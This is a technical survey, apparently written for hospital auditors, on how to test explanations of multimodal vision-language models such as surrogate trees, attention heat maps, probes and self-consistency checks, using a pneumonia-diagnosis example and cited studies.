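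Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested whether a surrogate that closely imitates a network keeps the network's advantage over simpler models. The surrogates were linear models instead of trees. The networks predicted numbers, so the study used $R^2$, the share of variation that predictions account for. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67.

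The surrogate predictably lost the network's advantage, since a linear model can hardly beat the best linear model for the data. The fall to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same cases, a linear correction could have removed about 85% of the network's remaining squared error. A well-trained network would seldom leave so much error that a linear correction could remove, and Eshbaugh gives no range for the result, so the size of this gap may be specific to one network. An auditor needs only the weaker conclusion that a surrogate can agree closely with a model and contain none of what makes the model better than a simple one.

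Eshbaugh also trained networks to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both this middle group and the richest tenth. The surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle group, but more accurately in the richest tenth. Measuring fidelity alone would not have revealed that the network had become unreliable there. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289, which an overall average would partly have hidden. A hospital should therefore measure fidelity for each site, scanner and age group.

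The auditor can check whether a surrogate tree captures the model's advantage by training another tree of the same size on the true diagnoses. Suppose the model is 94% accurate, this control tree 88% and the surrogate 87%. The surrogate then explains at most the part of the model's performance that a small tree could have achieved without the model.

### The cost of an exact copy

A tree that can grow without limit can sometimes reach 100% fidelity. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, show how to do this for one image at a time. LIMEtree divides the image into $d$ segments, hides different combinations of them, and records the probabilities the model assigns to several possible answers. It then fits a tree that branches on whether a segment is visible. There are $2^d$ combinations, so a tree with $2^d$ leaves can store the model's output for every one.

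An exact tree needs up to 1,024 leaves for ten segments and up to 1,048,576 for 20. An X-ray divided into ten segments and a note of ten words would also have 20 parts. The auditor would have to run the model more than a million times, and the tree would just list the model's answer for each combination of parts. A simpler model may need far fewer leaves, and only two if its answer depends on a single segment. But most segments shift a VLM's probabilities at least slightly, so a tree that copies the probabilities exactly will tend to be very large, even if one that copies only the final "yes" or "no" is not.

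Sokol and Flach intend users to merge segments into a few meaningful parts and then extract short answers from the tree, rather than read all of it. In a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, for example, hiding the ball changes the network's answer from "tennis ball" to "golden retriever", with a probability of 98%. This result is clear and useful, but the auditor can get it by running the model once, without fitting a tree.

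LIMEtree also has a less demanding guarantee. For each leaf, it finds the image in that leaf with the fewest hidden segments and replaces the leaf's value with the model's output for that image. The tree is then exact for one image per leaf, but less accurate for the others. On 100 photographs, the average error for the most likely answer rose from 0.0069 to 0.0144, which was still lower than the 0.0343 for LIME's linear surrogate. A developer who advertises "perfect fidelity" should therefore state which images the claim covers.

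Even a complete tree is exact only for images with the chosen cover. Sokol and Flach hid all but one segment of a photograph that the network had identified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. The probability was still 77% when they filled each hidden segment with its average colour, but it fell to 9% when they used black. Two complete trees, one for each cover, would contradict each other on this image even though both would have a fidelity of 100%.

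Exact copies are more practical when the original model consists of trees. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that converts a random forest or similar model into the smallest single tree with the same output for every possible input. This is a stronger guarantee than agreement on test cases. An exact copy is possible because each tree in the forest divides the inputs at a finite number of thresholds, so there are finitely many regions to check.

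Finding the smallest tree is still NP-hard, so the computing time is likely to grow very quickly in the worst case. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), the new tree's depth can reach the sum of the original trees' depths. Ten trees of depth 3 could therefore require a tree of depth 30, and many of its regions may contribute little to classifying real cases.

No such conversion is available for a whole VLM, because its thresholds do not lie on a short list of named features. The conversion could help with a system in which an image network produces a pneumonia score and a random forest combines that score with age and symptoms. The exact tree would show how the forest used the score, but the image network would still need its own explanation.

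### The tree may change when the sample changes

Two auditors can follow the same procedure on the same model and get different trees. If two questions are almost equally good choices for the top of the tree, a few cases can determine which one is used, and that choice affects every question below. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that what people learn from a surrogate may depend more on the sample used to build it than on the model.

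In an example from a breast cancer dataset, *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) fitted a tree of depth 3 to the same model 100 times, with new samples each time. The most common tree appeared in only 11 runs. Its first question was about the radius of the cell nuclei, while another tree's was about their perimeter. The perimeter of a roughly round nucleus is about $2\pi$ times its radius, so the two questions divide patients in nearly the same way.

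A stabilising procedure, which could increase the sample from 1,000 cases to as many as 100,000, raised the share of the most common tree to 94%. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) likewise shows that the best split becomes more stable as more cases are generated. It recommends measuring stability by first checking how often the software chooses each feature for a split, and then how much the threshold varies when it chooses the same feature.

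Realistic X-rays with matching notes are harder to generate in large numbers than rows of measurements, so an auditor will usually have to draw repeated samples from the existing cases. Munoz and colleagues did this with their census models and compared the features in each new tree with those in the original. They divided the number of features that appeared in both trees by the number that appeared in either. Two trees with six features each, two of them shared, would score 0.2. The average score was between 0.189 and 0.317. The trees had fidelities of 0.856 to 0.895, so agreement with the model evidently did not determine which features appeared in them.

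A stable tree can still split on the wrong feature. Even if the software always produces a tree that splits on the radius, the model may be using the perimeter. Sokol and Flach describe a similar problem with neighbouring parts of an image. In the photograph of the dog, one segment alone gave a probability of 77%, and adding the next most important segment raised it only to 81%. LIME still gave the two segments similar weights, about 0.4 and 0.3, because effects in its linear model are additive.

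Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) point out in *Deceptive AI Explanations* that an explanation can lead to the right decision and still misstate the reasons for it. To separate two correlated features, such as cloudy lungs and a cough, the auditor can change one input at a time or find patients with only one of the signs. If neither is possible, the accurate label for the split is "cloudy lungs or cough".

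### Trees that make the decision

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong about the model in a tenth of cases, and a user may not know which. If its fidelity were 100%, the original model would be unnecessary. Her argument also depends on the claim that interpretable models can often be as accurate as opaque ones.

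*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) supports that claim for many tasks. Models that rely on different features often have nearly the same accuracy, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. When this happens, a developer can choose a simple model and lose little accuracy. Ordinary software builds a tree by picking the best split at each step without looking ahead, and several studies gained a few percentage points of accuracy by optimising the whole tree at once.

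But Vidal and Ferry also observe that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks, and they consider explanations particularly important where a transparent model isn't feasible. Rudin's proposal is hard to apply to images because a tree needs named features, which another model usually has to extract. A hospital may also want to study a commercial system it can't replace. These are good reasons to use a surrogate to look for problems, but they don't make its explanation for an individual patient any more reliable.

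The hospital can use the control tree from earlier to test Rudin's claim on its own cases. If this small tree, trained on the true diagnoses, is as accurate as the VLM, the hospital can use it instead and has no need to explain the VLM. If the tree is much less accurate, the hospital knows how much accuracy it would lose by switching.

A surrogate tree, which imitates a model's decisions, can look identical to a tree that makes them, but changing a split in the surrogate affects only the explanation and not what happens to patients. The two are easy to confuse, and *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* uses "surrogate" for both, describing it as a stand-in for a complex model during either explanation or decision-making. A buyer should ask the developer whether the system would give the same answers without the tree.

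Developers can also combine a tree with a VLM by having the VLM answer each question in the tree. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four trees for recognising traffic signs, handwritten digits and everyday objects. A language model drafted the trees, and people refined them. Three VLMs (GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and Llama 3.2 11B Vision) were each tested both working through a tree and naming the object directly. They did worse with the tree in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

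One reason is that a wrong answer early in the tree cannot be corrected later. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through five questions without a mistake only 77% of the time. Mesabah and colleagues also found that the models often had correct information about how a class should look but failed to detect those features in the image. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy on questions about an object's attributes was 9.5 to 13.8 points lower when the models worked from the image than when they were given the name of the class. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 date from 2024, so newer models may make fewer mistakes, and Mesabah and colleagues suggest designing trees that can recover from them. The result shows that adding a readable tree can reduce accuracy, but it does not refute Rudin, because the VLM that answers the questions is itself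 opaque.

The path through such a tree faithfully records which answers led to the result but does not explain any of those answers. If the VLM outputs "yes" to "Is the lower left lung cloudy?", that answer may have come from the note. The auditor should therefore test each question separately, starting with an X-ray for which the correct answer is "no".

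## Whether the pictures help people judge answers and find errors

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in two patients and highlights a cloudy area in each X-ray. Both heat maps are faithful and pass the deletion test. One patient has pneumonia, but the other has fluid in the lungs from heart failure, so the model's second diagnosis is wrong. Because the maps look alike, a doctor can't use them to decide which diagnosis to accept.

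To help someone decide whether to trust an answer, a picture has to look different when the answer is wrong. In error analysis, a developer has a few hundred wrong answers and wants to know what they have in common, such as a scanner or a phrase in the notes. For this, the picture has to help the developer find a cause that nobody had suspected.

### Does focused attention mean a correct answer?

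Mann and colleagues tested the common assumption that a vision-language model is more reliable when its attention map shows one compact bright spot. They used LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models with 3 to 7 billion weights. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), covers largely the same experiments.

For each answer, they averaged the attention over all heads and all words of the answer, which gave each image patch $s$ a share $m_s$ of the total. They measured how widely the attention was spread by its entropy,

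$$H=-\sum_s m_s\log m_s,$$

which is 0 if one patch gets everything and reaches its maximum when all patches get the same. They also counted the separate bright areas on the map.

Over 3,090 questions, the correlation between entropy and correctness was −0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024). The correlation between the number of bright areas and correctness was 0.001 (−0.034 to 0.036). Both should be clearly negative if focus were a sign of a correct answer. Even at the lower end of the first interval, −0.047, entropy would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

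The 3,090 questions mix yes/no questions from POPE with counting, spatial and open-ended ones, so opposite trends could have cancelled out. But even on POPE alone, focus predicted correctness no better than guessing (AUC 0.50 for each model). Mann and colleagues also describe cases where focus misleads in each direction. Attention was tightly concentrated on the relevant object in about 15% of a sample of LLaVA's wrong answers, and it was scattered in about 22% of correct cases, mostly for questions such as "Is this a rainy day?", where the evidence is spread over the whole scene.

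Attention maps contain some information about whether an answer is correct. A classifier that Mann and colleagues trained on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers reached an AUC of 0.725 on POPE. But it used 18,432 numbers per answer, and nobody could make the same judgement by looking at a heat map. A classifier that received only 11 summary features, such as the entropy in each layer, was right 52–55% of the time.

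The masking experiment described earlier, in which hiding the most attended patches lowered accuracy, doesn't contradict this, because a model can rely on a patch and still interpret it incorrectly.

### Better warnings of a wrong answer

Mann and colleagues compared attention with three other signals on POPE. The table gives the AUC for separating correct answers from wrong ones.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
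| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focus of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Self-consistency | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Mann and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measured self-consistency, the share of answers that matched the most common one. Self-consistency had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness, the highest of any signal based on the models' outputs alone. When all ten answers agreed, they were correct 90.8% of the time.

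In one of their examples, LLaVA counted four baseball players in a picture of three, with a probability of 92% for the word "Four". The heat map of its attention showed three separate spots, which matched the correct count but didn't explain the wrong answer. On counting questions like this one, repeated sampling often produced both "Four" and "Three", so it can help by revealing uncertainty that a single confident answer hides.

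Self-consistency is much less useful for finding errors caused by a shortcut, because the shortcut leads to the same answer each time. Model A from the earlier comparison gets its answer almost entirely from the word "cough". For a patient with a cough from an ordinary cold, it would probably report pneumonia in all ten runs.

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers at one layer to predict whether an answer is correct. It needs only a single run of the model, but it first needs training on answers known to be right or wrong. Its performance depends heavily on the choice of probe and layer. A simple linear probe on LLaVA's final layer had an AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.956 for the best probe.

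The scores above 0.95 also seem to depend on the benchmark. On VQA v2's photograph questions, the probes scored between 0.745 and 0.795. For PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, the model's own confidence scored higher, at 0.892. Across four question sets, the probe beat confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons. The scores for one of these sets, the 90 open-ended questions of LLaVA-Bench, are doubtful. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* lists the same three probe scores for it as for POPE, while the other paper gives PaliGemma 0.834 instead of 0.738.

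Even an accurate probe doesn't explain the model's answer. When Mann and colleagues switched off the five neurons that mattered most to LLaVA's probe, the model lost four correct answers out of 200. It lost none when they switched off five random neurons. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, switching off the top ten changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. A doctor can therefore use the probe to decide which answers to check again, but not to learn what to check in them. For questions about whether an object is present, Mann and colleagues recommend using probes rather than heat maps to judge whether to trust an answer, if the AUC on new cases is at least 0.90. Below that, they suggest self-consistency.

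Another easy way to check a model's answers is to ask the same question in opposite forms. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models pairs of photographs that differed in one detail and asked, separately, whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so on 16.5% and 37.5%.

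When two answers contradict each other, one of them must be wrong, but a low contradiction rate doesn't necessarily mean the answers are right. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 12.2% on hard ones, possibly because a model that completely misses a small difference between two pictures will consistently treat them as identical.

### The right place and the wrong answer

Entropy measures how concentrated a model's attention is, but a radiologist looking at a heat map is more likely to check whether the attention is on the right part of the image. *Seeing but Not Believing*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, examined where models attend, using questions for which people had marked the area that contains the answer.

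As mentioned earlier, the deeper layers often attended to the right evidence even when the answer was wrong. Similarly, when Mann and colleagues asked PaliGemma whether a dog was wearing a collar, the model's attention was concentrated on the dog, but it wrongly answered "No".

*Seeing but Not Believing* compares average attention, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers fit this pattern. The 15% that Mann and colleagues found for LLaVA is a rough indication for one model and one type of question.

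The study also used the attention maps to improve the models' answers. It darkened the parts of each image that had received little attention, then ran the model on the altered image. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models and four sets of questions about documents and other images containing text. Telling the models to pay attention to the visual evidence had almost no effect.

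Only half of these models used their own attention maps, so only their results are evidence that a VLM had found the answer's location and failed to use it. These were the Qwen and Gemma models, which gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. For the LLaVA and InternVL models, the researchers used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL because of a memory problem in the software. The largest gain, 11.1 points for a LLaVA model, may therefore show only that Qwen2.5-VL had found the right place.

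The maps also matched the marked areas partly because of how the researchers selected layers. When they averaged all layers, attention distinguished marked patches from unmarked ones with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.76. They then kept the 10% of layers that best matched human markings on a small set of examples and cleaned up the result, which raised the AUC to between 0.79 and 0.85. This makes sense for improving answers, but it also means the maps are plausible as explanations partly because the researchers chose layers that agreed with people.

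### Can people predict what the model will do?

A doctor might still learn something from heat maps that these statistics miss. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations helped 280 paid online workers predict a model's behavior. The model answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers.

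Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 images, the first 50 for practice and the rest for the test. One task was to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and the other was to predict its exact answer. During practice, some workers were immediately shown what the model had done. Some also saw an explanation, which was an attention map over the image and the question, a Grad-CAM map, or a chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers.

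| Prediction | Simple strategy | Workers without feedback | Workers with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will the model be correct? | 58.3% (always "yes") | 62.7% | About 75.8% |
| What exactly will it answer? | 31.4% (its usual answer to that question) | 21.3% | 51.1% |

Feedback on 50 examples helped workers a great deal. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. Chandrasekaran and colleagues base this finding partly on overlapping confidence intervals, so they could have missed a small benefit, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as that of feedback.

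The maps may have contained useful information that the workers didn't notice. A classifier that received the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73.1% accuracy. A similar classifier that received ordinary image features instead of the map reached 65%. The researchers tried the tasks themselves and reported that it was easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

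This model was much weaker than current VLMs, and the patterns in its answers were easy to learn. For example, it often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" regardless of the image. Feedback might help less with a model whose errors are rarer and less regular. The experiment also measured how well people could predict the model's behavior, while a doctor has to decide whether to accept an answer.

To show whether an explanation helps people judge a model's answers, a study has to report how often they accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right. Without heat maps, doctors accept 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With heat maps, they accept 95% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones.

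| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without heat maps | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| With heat maps | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 81 of 100 |

The doctors have become more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, and three more patients have a wrong answer that nobody caught. The number of good decisions still rises by one, so a study that reported only the total would show a slight benefit.

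### A cue that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked people to accept or reject a whole model. Some of the models relied on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, like the metal token on the hospital X-rays. All the models classified only images.

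The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three explanations. SmoothGrad is the heat-map method described earlier. TCAV measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user names and illustrates with examples, such as stripes. The third explanation showed the training images with the most influence on an answer. The median ratings were:

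| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Model with cue, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model with cue, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the faulty models, and that only TCAV did so after a warning. This is correct if rejection means a rating below 3, but the heat maps seem to have had some effect. Without a warning, participants who saw no explanation gave both the faulty and the sound models a median rating of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad gave the faulty models a 3. A 3 indicates hesitation, and a hospital might still buy the model. The medians are also fairly coarse. Warned participants who saw no explanation rated the faulty models higher than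 the sound ones, which is hard to explain except by chance.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared heat maps with a known correct answer. In one test, they took X-rays of children's hands, from which a network estimates the stage of bone development, and added a hospital's initials to every image from children before puberty. They then added the initials to other images to check which networks had learned this shortcut. They counted a network as relying on the initials if this changed more than 85% of its answers to "before puberty", and as sound if it changed fewer than 10%.

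If a network relies on the tag, an ideal map of a tagged image highlights only the tag. The next table shows how similar the real maps were to that ideal, measured by SSIM, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

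The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients from the sound network were closer to the ideal (0.76) than those from the faulty one (0.71). An auditor who sees colour on a tag therefore can't conclude that the model uses it. A better test is to add the tag to other images and count the changed answers, as the researchers did to sort the networks.

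That test requires someone to suspect the tag first. If the auditor looks only at images without the tag, no map can highlight it. The methods did worse still when the cue was a blurred background, which doesn't stand out as an object even when a map colours it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a simple artificial test, a perfect heat map scored 1.000 on the measure for known cues, and pure noise scored 0.965. They propose measuring how well a classifier can tell whether an explanation came from a faulty model. A score of 0.5 would mean the explanation contains no usable information.

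For each of three cues, the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and judged those of the remaining 30. On simple computer-generated shapes, it was right for 83% of heat maps when the cue was a stripe, 80% when it was a small square and 72% when it was noise over the whole image. It did better when the explanations were influential training images, at 88%, 89% and 80%. The classifier could often recognise a network that relied on the cue even from a heat map of an image without it, as long as the image belonged to the class that the cue had accompanied in training.

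These results show that heat maps can contain evidence of a shortcut. But the classifier learned from 140 networks with known labels, all tested with the same cue it later had to detect, whereas a hospital has one model and doesn't know the cue. Cardozo and colleagues also say that people often can't see the differences, which fits the ratings that Adebayo and colleagues collected.

### Where explanations did help

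In *MultiViz*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) report much better results with a tool for multimodal models. The tool first highlights parts of each input separately, then adds the interactions between inputs, such as the parts of an image that matter together with the word "birds". It also shows individual features from the model's last internal layer, each with other cases that strongly activate it. Finally, it lists how much each feature contributes to the answer.

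In one study, participants predicted LXMERT's answers to 20 questions about photographs. Three people worked with each version of the tool, so each version produced 60 predictions:

| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Highlights on each input | 33 of 60 |
| And interactions between the inputs | 39 of 60 |
| And highlights for individual features | 37 of 60 |
| And other cases with the same features | 43 of 60 |
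| And each feature's contribution to the answer | 49 of 60 |

The total gain is probably real, and a repeat of the full version with 100 questions gave 80%. With three people per version, the smaller steps could easily be chance. The table also has no row for people who saw no explanation, so it doesn't show whether the highlights alone helped. More than half the gain came with the last two additions. One shows people related cases, which may help for the same reason that feedback helped in 2018. The other comes close to showing how the model computes its answer.

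In the error-analysis study, participants sorted 20 wrong answers by whether the model had misread one input, failed to combine the inputs, or drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Five people used the tool and five did not. For the LXMERT questions, average confidence on a five-point scale was 4.21 with the tool, compared with 2.15 without it. Agreement between participants was 0.60 with the tool, compared with 0.14 without it, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

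Liang and colleagues used confidence and agreement because nobody knew the correct categories. But people who see the same picture may agree and all be wrong, as one of the paper's examples shows.

Liang and colleagues found that two of the five features most active when LXMERT answered wrongly responded to questions about colour. The model was right on only 5.5% of the questions where either the correct answer or its own answer was "blue", and its mistakes on these questions made up 8.8% of all its errors. The highlights covered the right objects, so the researchers placed the fault in the final stage, where the model draws its conclusion. They then read the code and found that widely used software had swapped the red and blue channels of each image before the model received it. The group of errors had led them to a real bug, but the highlights had led them to blame the wrong stage.

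*MultiViz* reports success and Adebayo and colleagues mostly report failure, partly because the tasks were different. Liang and colleagues started with answers they knew were wrong and looked for what those answers had in common, while the participants who rated dog classifiers had to decide whether there was a fault at all. The studies also measured success differently. Adebayo and colleagues had planted the cue, so they could check whether people rejected the right models. Most of the benefits in *MultiViz* are in confidence, agreement and the ability to predict answers. The colour bug is the exception, because it was confirmed in the code.

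### Search the embeddings for groups of errors

A developer can look for such groups without any picture. The simplest method is to calculate the error rate for every hospital, scanner and age group on record. The results are easy to read, but this method can't find a cause that nobody recorded.

Clustering the embeddings can help a developer find unrecorded causes of error. The developer sorts the cases into groups with similar embeddings, calculates each group's error rate, and opens the cases in the worst groups. The clustering should use the original embeddings rather than the t-SNE coordinates, since a t-SNE plot can exaggerate or hide groups. The developer then has to work out what the cases share, and may settle on the wrong feature.

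The third method, which exposed the colour bug, ranks single internal features by how active they are on wrong answers. It can find a problem that affects too few cases to form a cluster, or one that affects cases that are otherwise very different, such as photographs of a blue car and a blue cup. But a feature may be active on many errors because it is active on many cases, so the developer should also check how active it is on correct answers.

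Any search through many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 2,000 cases, and the developer divides the cases into 50 clusters of 40, which average four errors each. If the errors were spread at random, each cluster would have about a 4% chance of containing eight or more, so about two of the 50 clusters would have at least double the average error rate. The developer should therefore write down what seems to define a bad cluster, collect new cases that fit the description, and calculate the error rate on those.

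For a multimodal model, the choice of embedding also determines which errors the search can find. Image embeddings can group X-rays from one scanner, and text embeddings can group notes that share a phrase. But a model might wrongly report disease whenever one side of the chest is white and the note says that lung was removed. Many similar X-rays would come from patients who do have the disease, and many similar notes would accompany X-rays that the model reads correctly. The errors may therefore form a clear group only in a layer after the model has combined the image and text.

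None of these methods can find a shortcut that produces correct answers. Recognising the hospital helped Zech and colleagues' network rank patients correctly in the data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, so a search for errors in those data could easily have missed the shortcut. To expose it, a developer needs cases where recognising the hospital doesn't help predict the diagnosis, such as X-rays from a third hospital or a test set with equal pneumonia rates at the two original hospitals.

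## What a multimodal system must supply before the pictures are used

A hospital buying a pneumonia model can require it to pass these tests before doctors see its pictures. The hospital can't assume that a published explanation method has already passed similar tests, because Kibria and colleagues found that researchers evaluate explanations of multimodal models in largely unsystematic ways.

### Access to the model

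The tests that an auditor can run depend on what the developer provides:

| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Weights and gradients | Compute gradient and relevancy maps, and scramble the model |
| Attention weights | Compute raw attention maps and rollout |
| Embeddings | Check a t-SNE plot or train a hidden-state probe |
| Probabilities of answer words | Compute answer margins and causal maps |
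| Answers only | Count changed answers, edit inputs and fit a surrogate tree |

With an open model, the hospital has all of these. With a closed commercial model, the developer keeps the weights, so gradient and attention maps can come only from the developer. Some methods still work without the weights. The strips in *AnswerMap* worked on GPT-6-sol, which supplied answer probabilities. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash using only written answers and explanations. The outputs a developer offers can differ between models and change over time, so the contract should name the ones the hospital needs and the exact model version.

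A developer who can't get gradients from a closed model may compute the heat map on an open one instead. That map explains the open model, even if the two models give the same answer.

If the model returns only words, the auditor can estimate the probability of "yes" by asking the same question repeatedly, provided the answers vary. In the earlier four-patch example, hiding the lower left patch cut the margin from 2.0 to 1.1, which lowered the probability of "yes" from 88% to 75%. Two hundred runs of each version of the image would usually reveal the difference. Hiding the upper left patch cut the margin only to 1.9, and detecting that would take more than 7,000 runs of each version.

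An auditor also needs only a model's answers to test what it says about how it uses its inputs. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) does this by asking a model what it would answer with a different set of inputs, then supplying that set and comparing the answers. An auditor could ask the pneumonia model what it would answer without the X-ray, then remove the X-ray. A correct prediction shows that the model's statement matches its behaviour, but not that a heat map does.

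### Remove an input and compare the maps

Agarwal proposes three requirements for explanations of multimodal models: modality influence, synergistic faithfulness and unified stability. The requirements have no thresholds, so an auditor has to choose them.

Modality influence compares two changes. Let $x_{-m}$ be the case with input $m$ replaced by something neutral, such as a blank image, and let $E_m$ be the heat map for that input. Then

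$$\Delta f_m=|f(x)-f(x_{-m})|,\qquad \Delta E_m=\|E_m(x)-E_m(x_{-m})\|,$$

$$\Delta E_m\ \ge\ \alpha_m\,\Delta f_m-\beta_m,$$

for every case, with constants $\alpha_m>0$ and $\beta_m\ge0$. If removing the X-ray changes the output a lot, the X-ray's heat map has to change a lot too.

Removing the X-ray moved the margin by 0.1 in Model A, which relied on the note, and by 1.7 in Model B, which needed both inputs. Suppose the software scales each map so that its one red patch scores 1, and the patch disappears when the image is blank. Both maps then change by 1. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the minimum change required is 0.75 for Model B's map and −0.05 for Model A's, which any map would meet. Both maps pass, although Model A's overstates how much the X-ray mattered.

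Agarwal intends the requirement to catch this error, writing that the map should hardly change if the output doesn't. But the inequality sets only a lower limit on the map's change. An auditor can add an upper limit, such as $\Delta E_m\le2\Delta f_m+0.1$. This lets the map change by up to 3.5 for Model B but only 0.3 for Model A, whose map now fails.

The constants also need to be chosen in advance. If $f$ is a probability, $\Delta f_m$ can't exceed 1, so setting $\beta_m=\alpha_m$ lets every explanation pass. Even an edge detector can meet a reasonable lower limit, because its edges disappear when the image is blank.

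The replacement for a missing input can also receive credit of its own. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and complete medical data. The model predicted who would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly kinds of data, such as brain scans for amyloid protein and tests of spinal fluid, and filled the gaps in five different ways. The share of credit that went to the set $M$ of missing inputs was

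$$\frac{\sum_{k\in M}|\phi_k|}{\sum_{k}|\phi_k|},$$

where $\phi_k$ is the Shapley value of input $k$. This share was 12–23% on average, depending on how Kamalov filled the gaps, and 28–45% when all four kinds of data were missing. It was lowest when the model also received a signal that the data were missing.

The share credited to a missing input depends on what the Shapley calculation substitutes when it leaves that input out. If it substitutes the same fixed value that the system used to fill the gap, nothing changes, so the score must be zero. A score above zero may also describe the model accurately, because the model can respond to a filled-in value. But that score would mislead a doctor who thought the patient had had the scan, so the display should list the missing inputs and leave their maps blank.

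A written summary next to the picture needs the same check. When Kamalov had language models turn the scores into reports, the open models' reports mentioned missing data in 48% of cases without special instructions, and in 88% when the prompt listed what was missing. The reports were much less reliable on whether a missing test would change the prediction, until software checked each such statement against the prediction model.

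### Keep or remove the highlighted parts

Synergistic faithfulness applies the keep and remove conditions given earlier to each input in turn. If removing the highlighted part must lower the margin by at least 0.5, Model B passes on both inputs, but Model A fails on the X-ray because removing the cloudy patch barely lowers its margin. This test therefore reveals the shortcut, which the separate heat maps didn't show.

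But no map of the X-ray could pass the test for Model A, even a correct one that highlights nothing. The auditor can't tell from this failure alone whether the problem is the map or how the model uses the image. If either input is enough for the answer, correct maps of both inputs fail, because the model can still answer from one when the other is removed. A map that highlights the whole X-ray can pass the test for Model B, so the auditor also has to limit the size of the highlighted area.

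Despite the word "synergistic", the test doesn't measure whether the inputs work together. A purely additive model could pass it as easily as Model B, so the auditor also has to measure the cross-modal interaction.

### Make small changes to either input

Unified stability limits how much the maps may change when the inputs barely do:

$$\|E_m(x)-E_m(x')\|\le L'_m\,\|x_m-x'_m\|,$$

$$\|E_n(x+\delta_m)-E_n(x)\|\le L_{n,m}\,\|\delta_m\|.$$

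In the first line, $x'$ replaces input $m$ with a version that has the same meaning, such as a note with "coughing" instead of "has a cough". In the second, $\delta_m$ is a tiny change to input $m$, and $E_n$ is the map for the other input. Slightly brightening the X-ray should therefore hardly change the highlights in the note. The constants $L'_m$ and $L_{n,m}$ limit how fast the maps can change.

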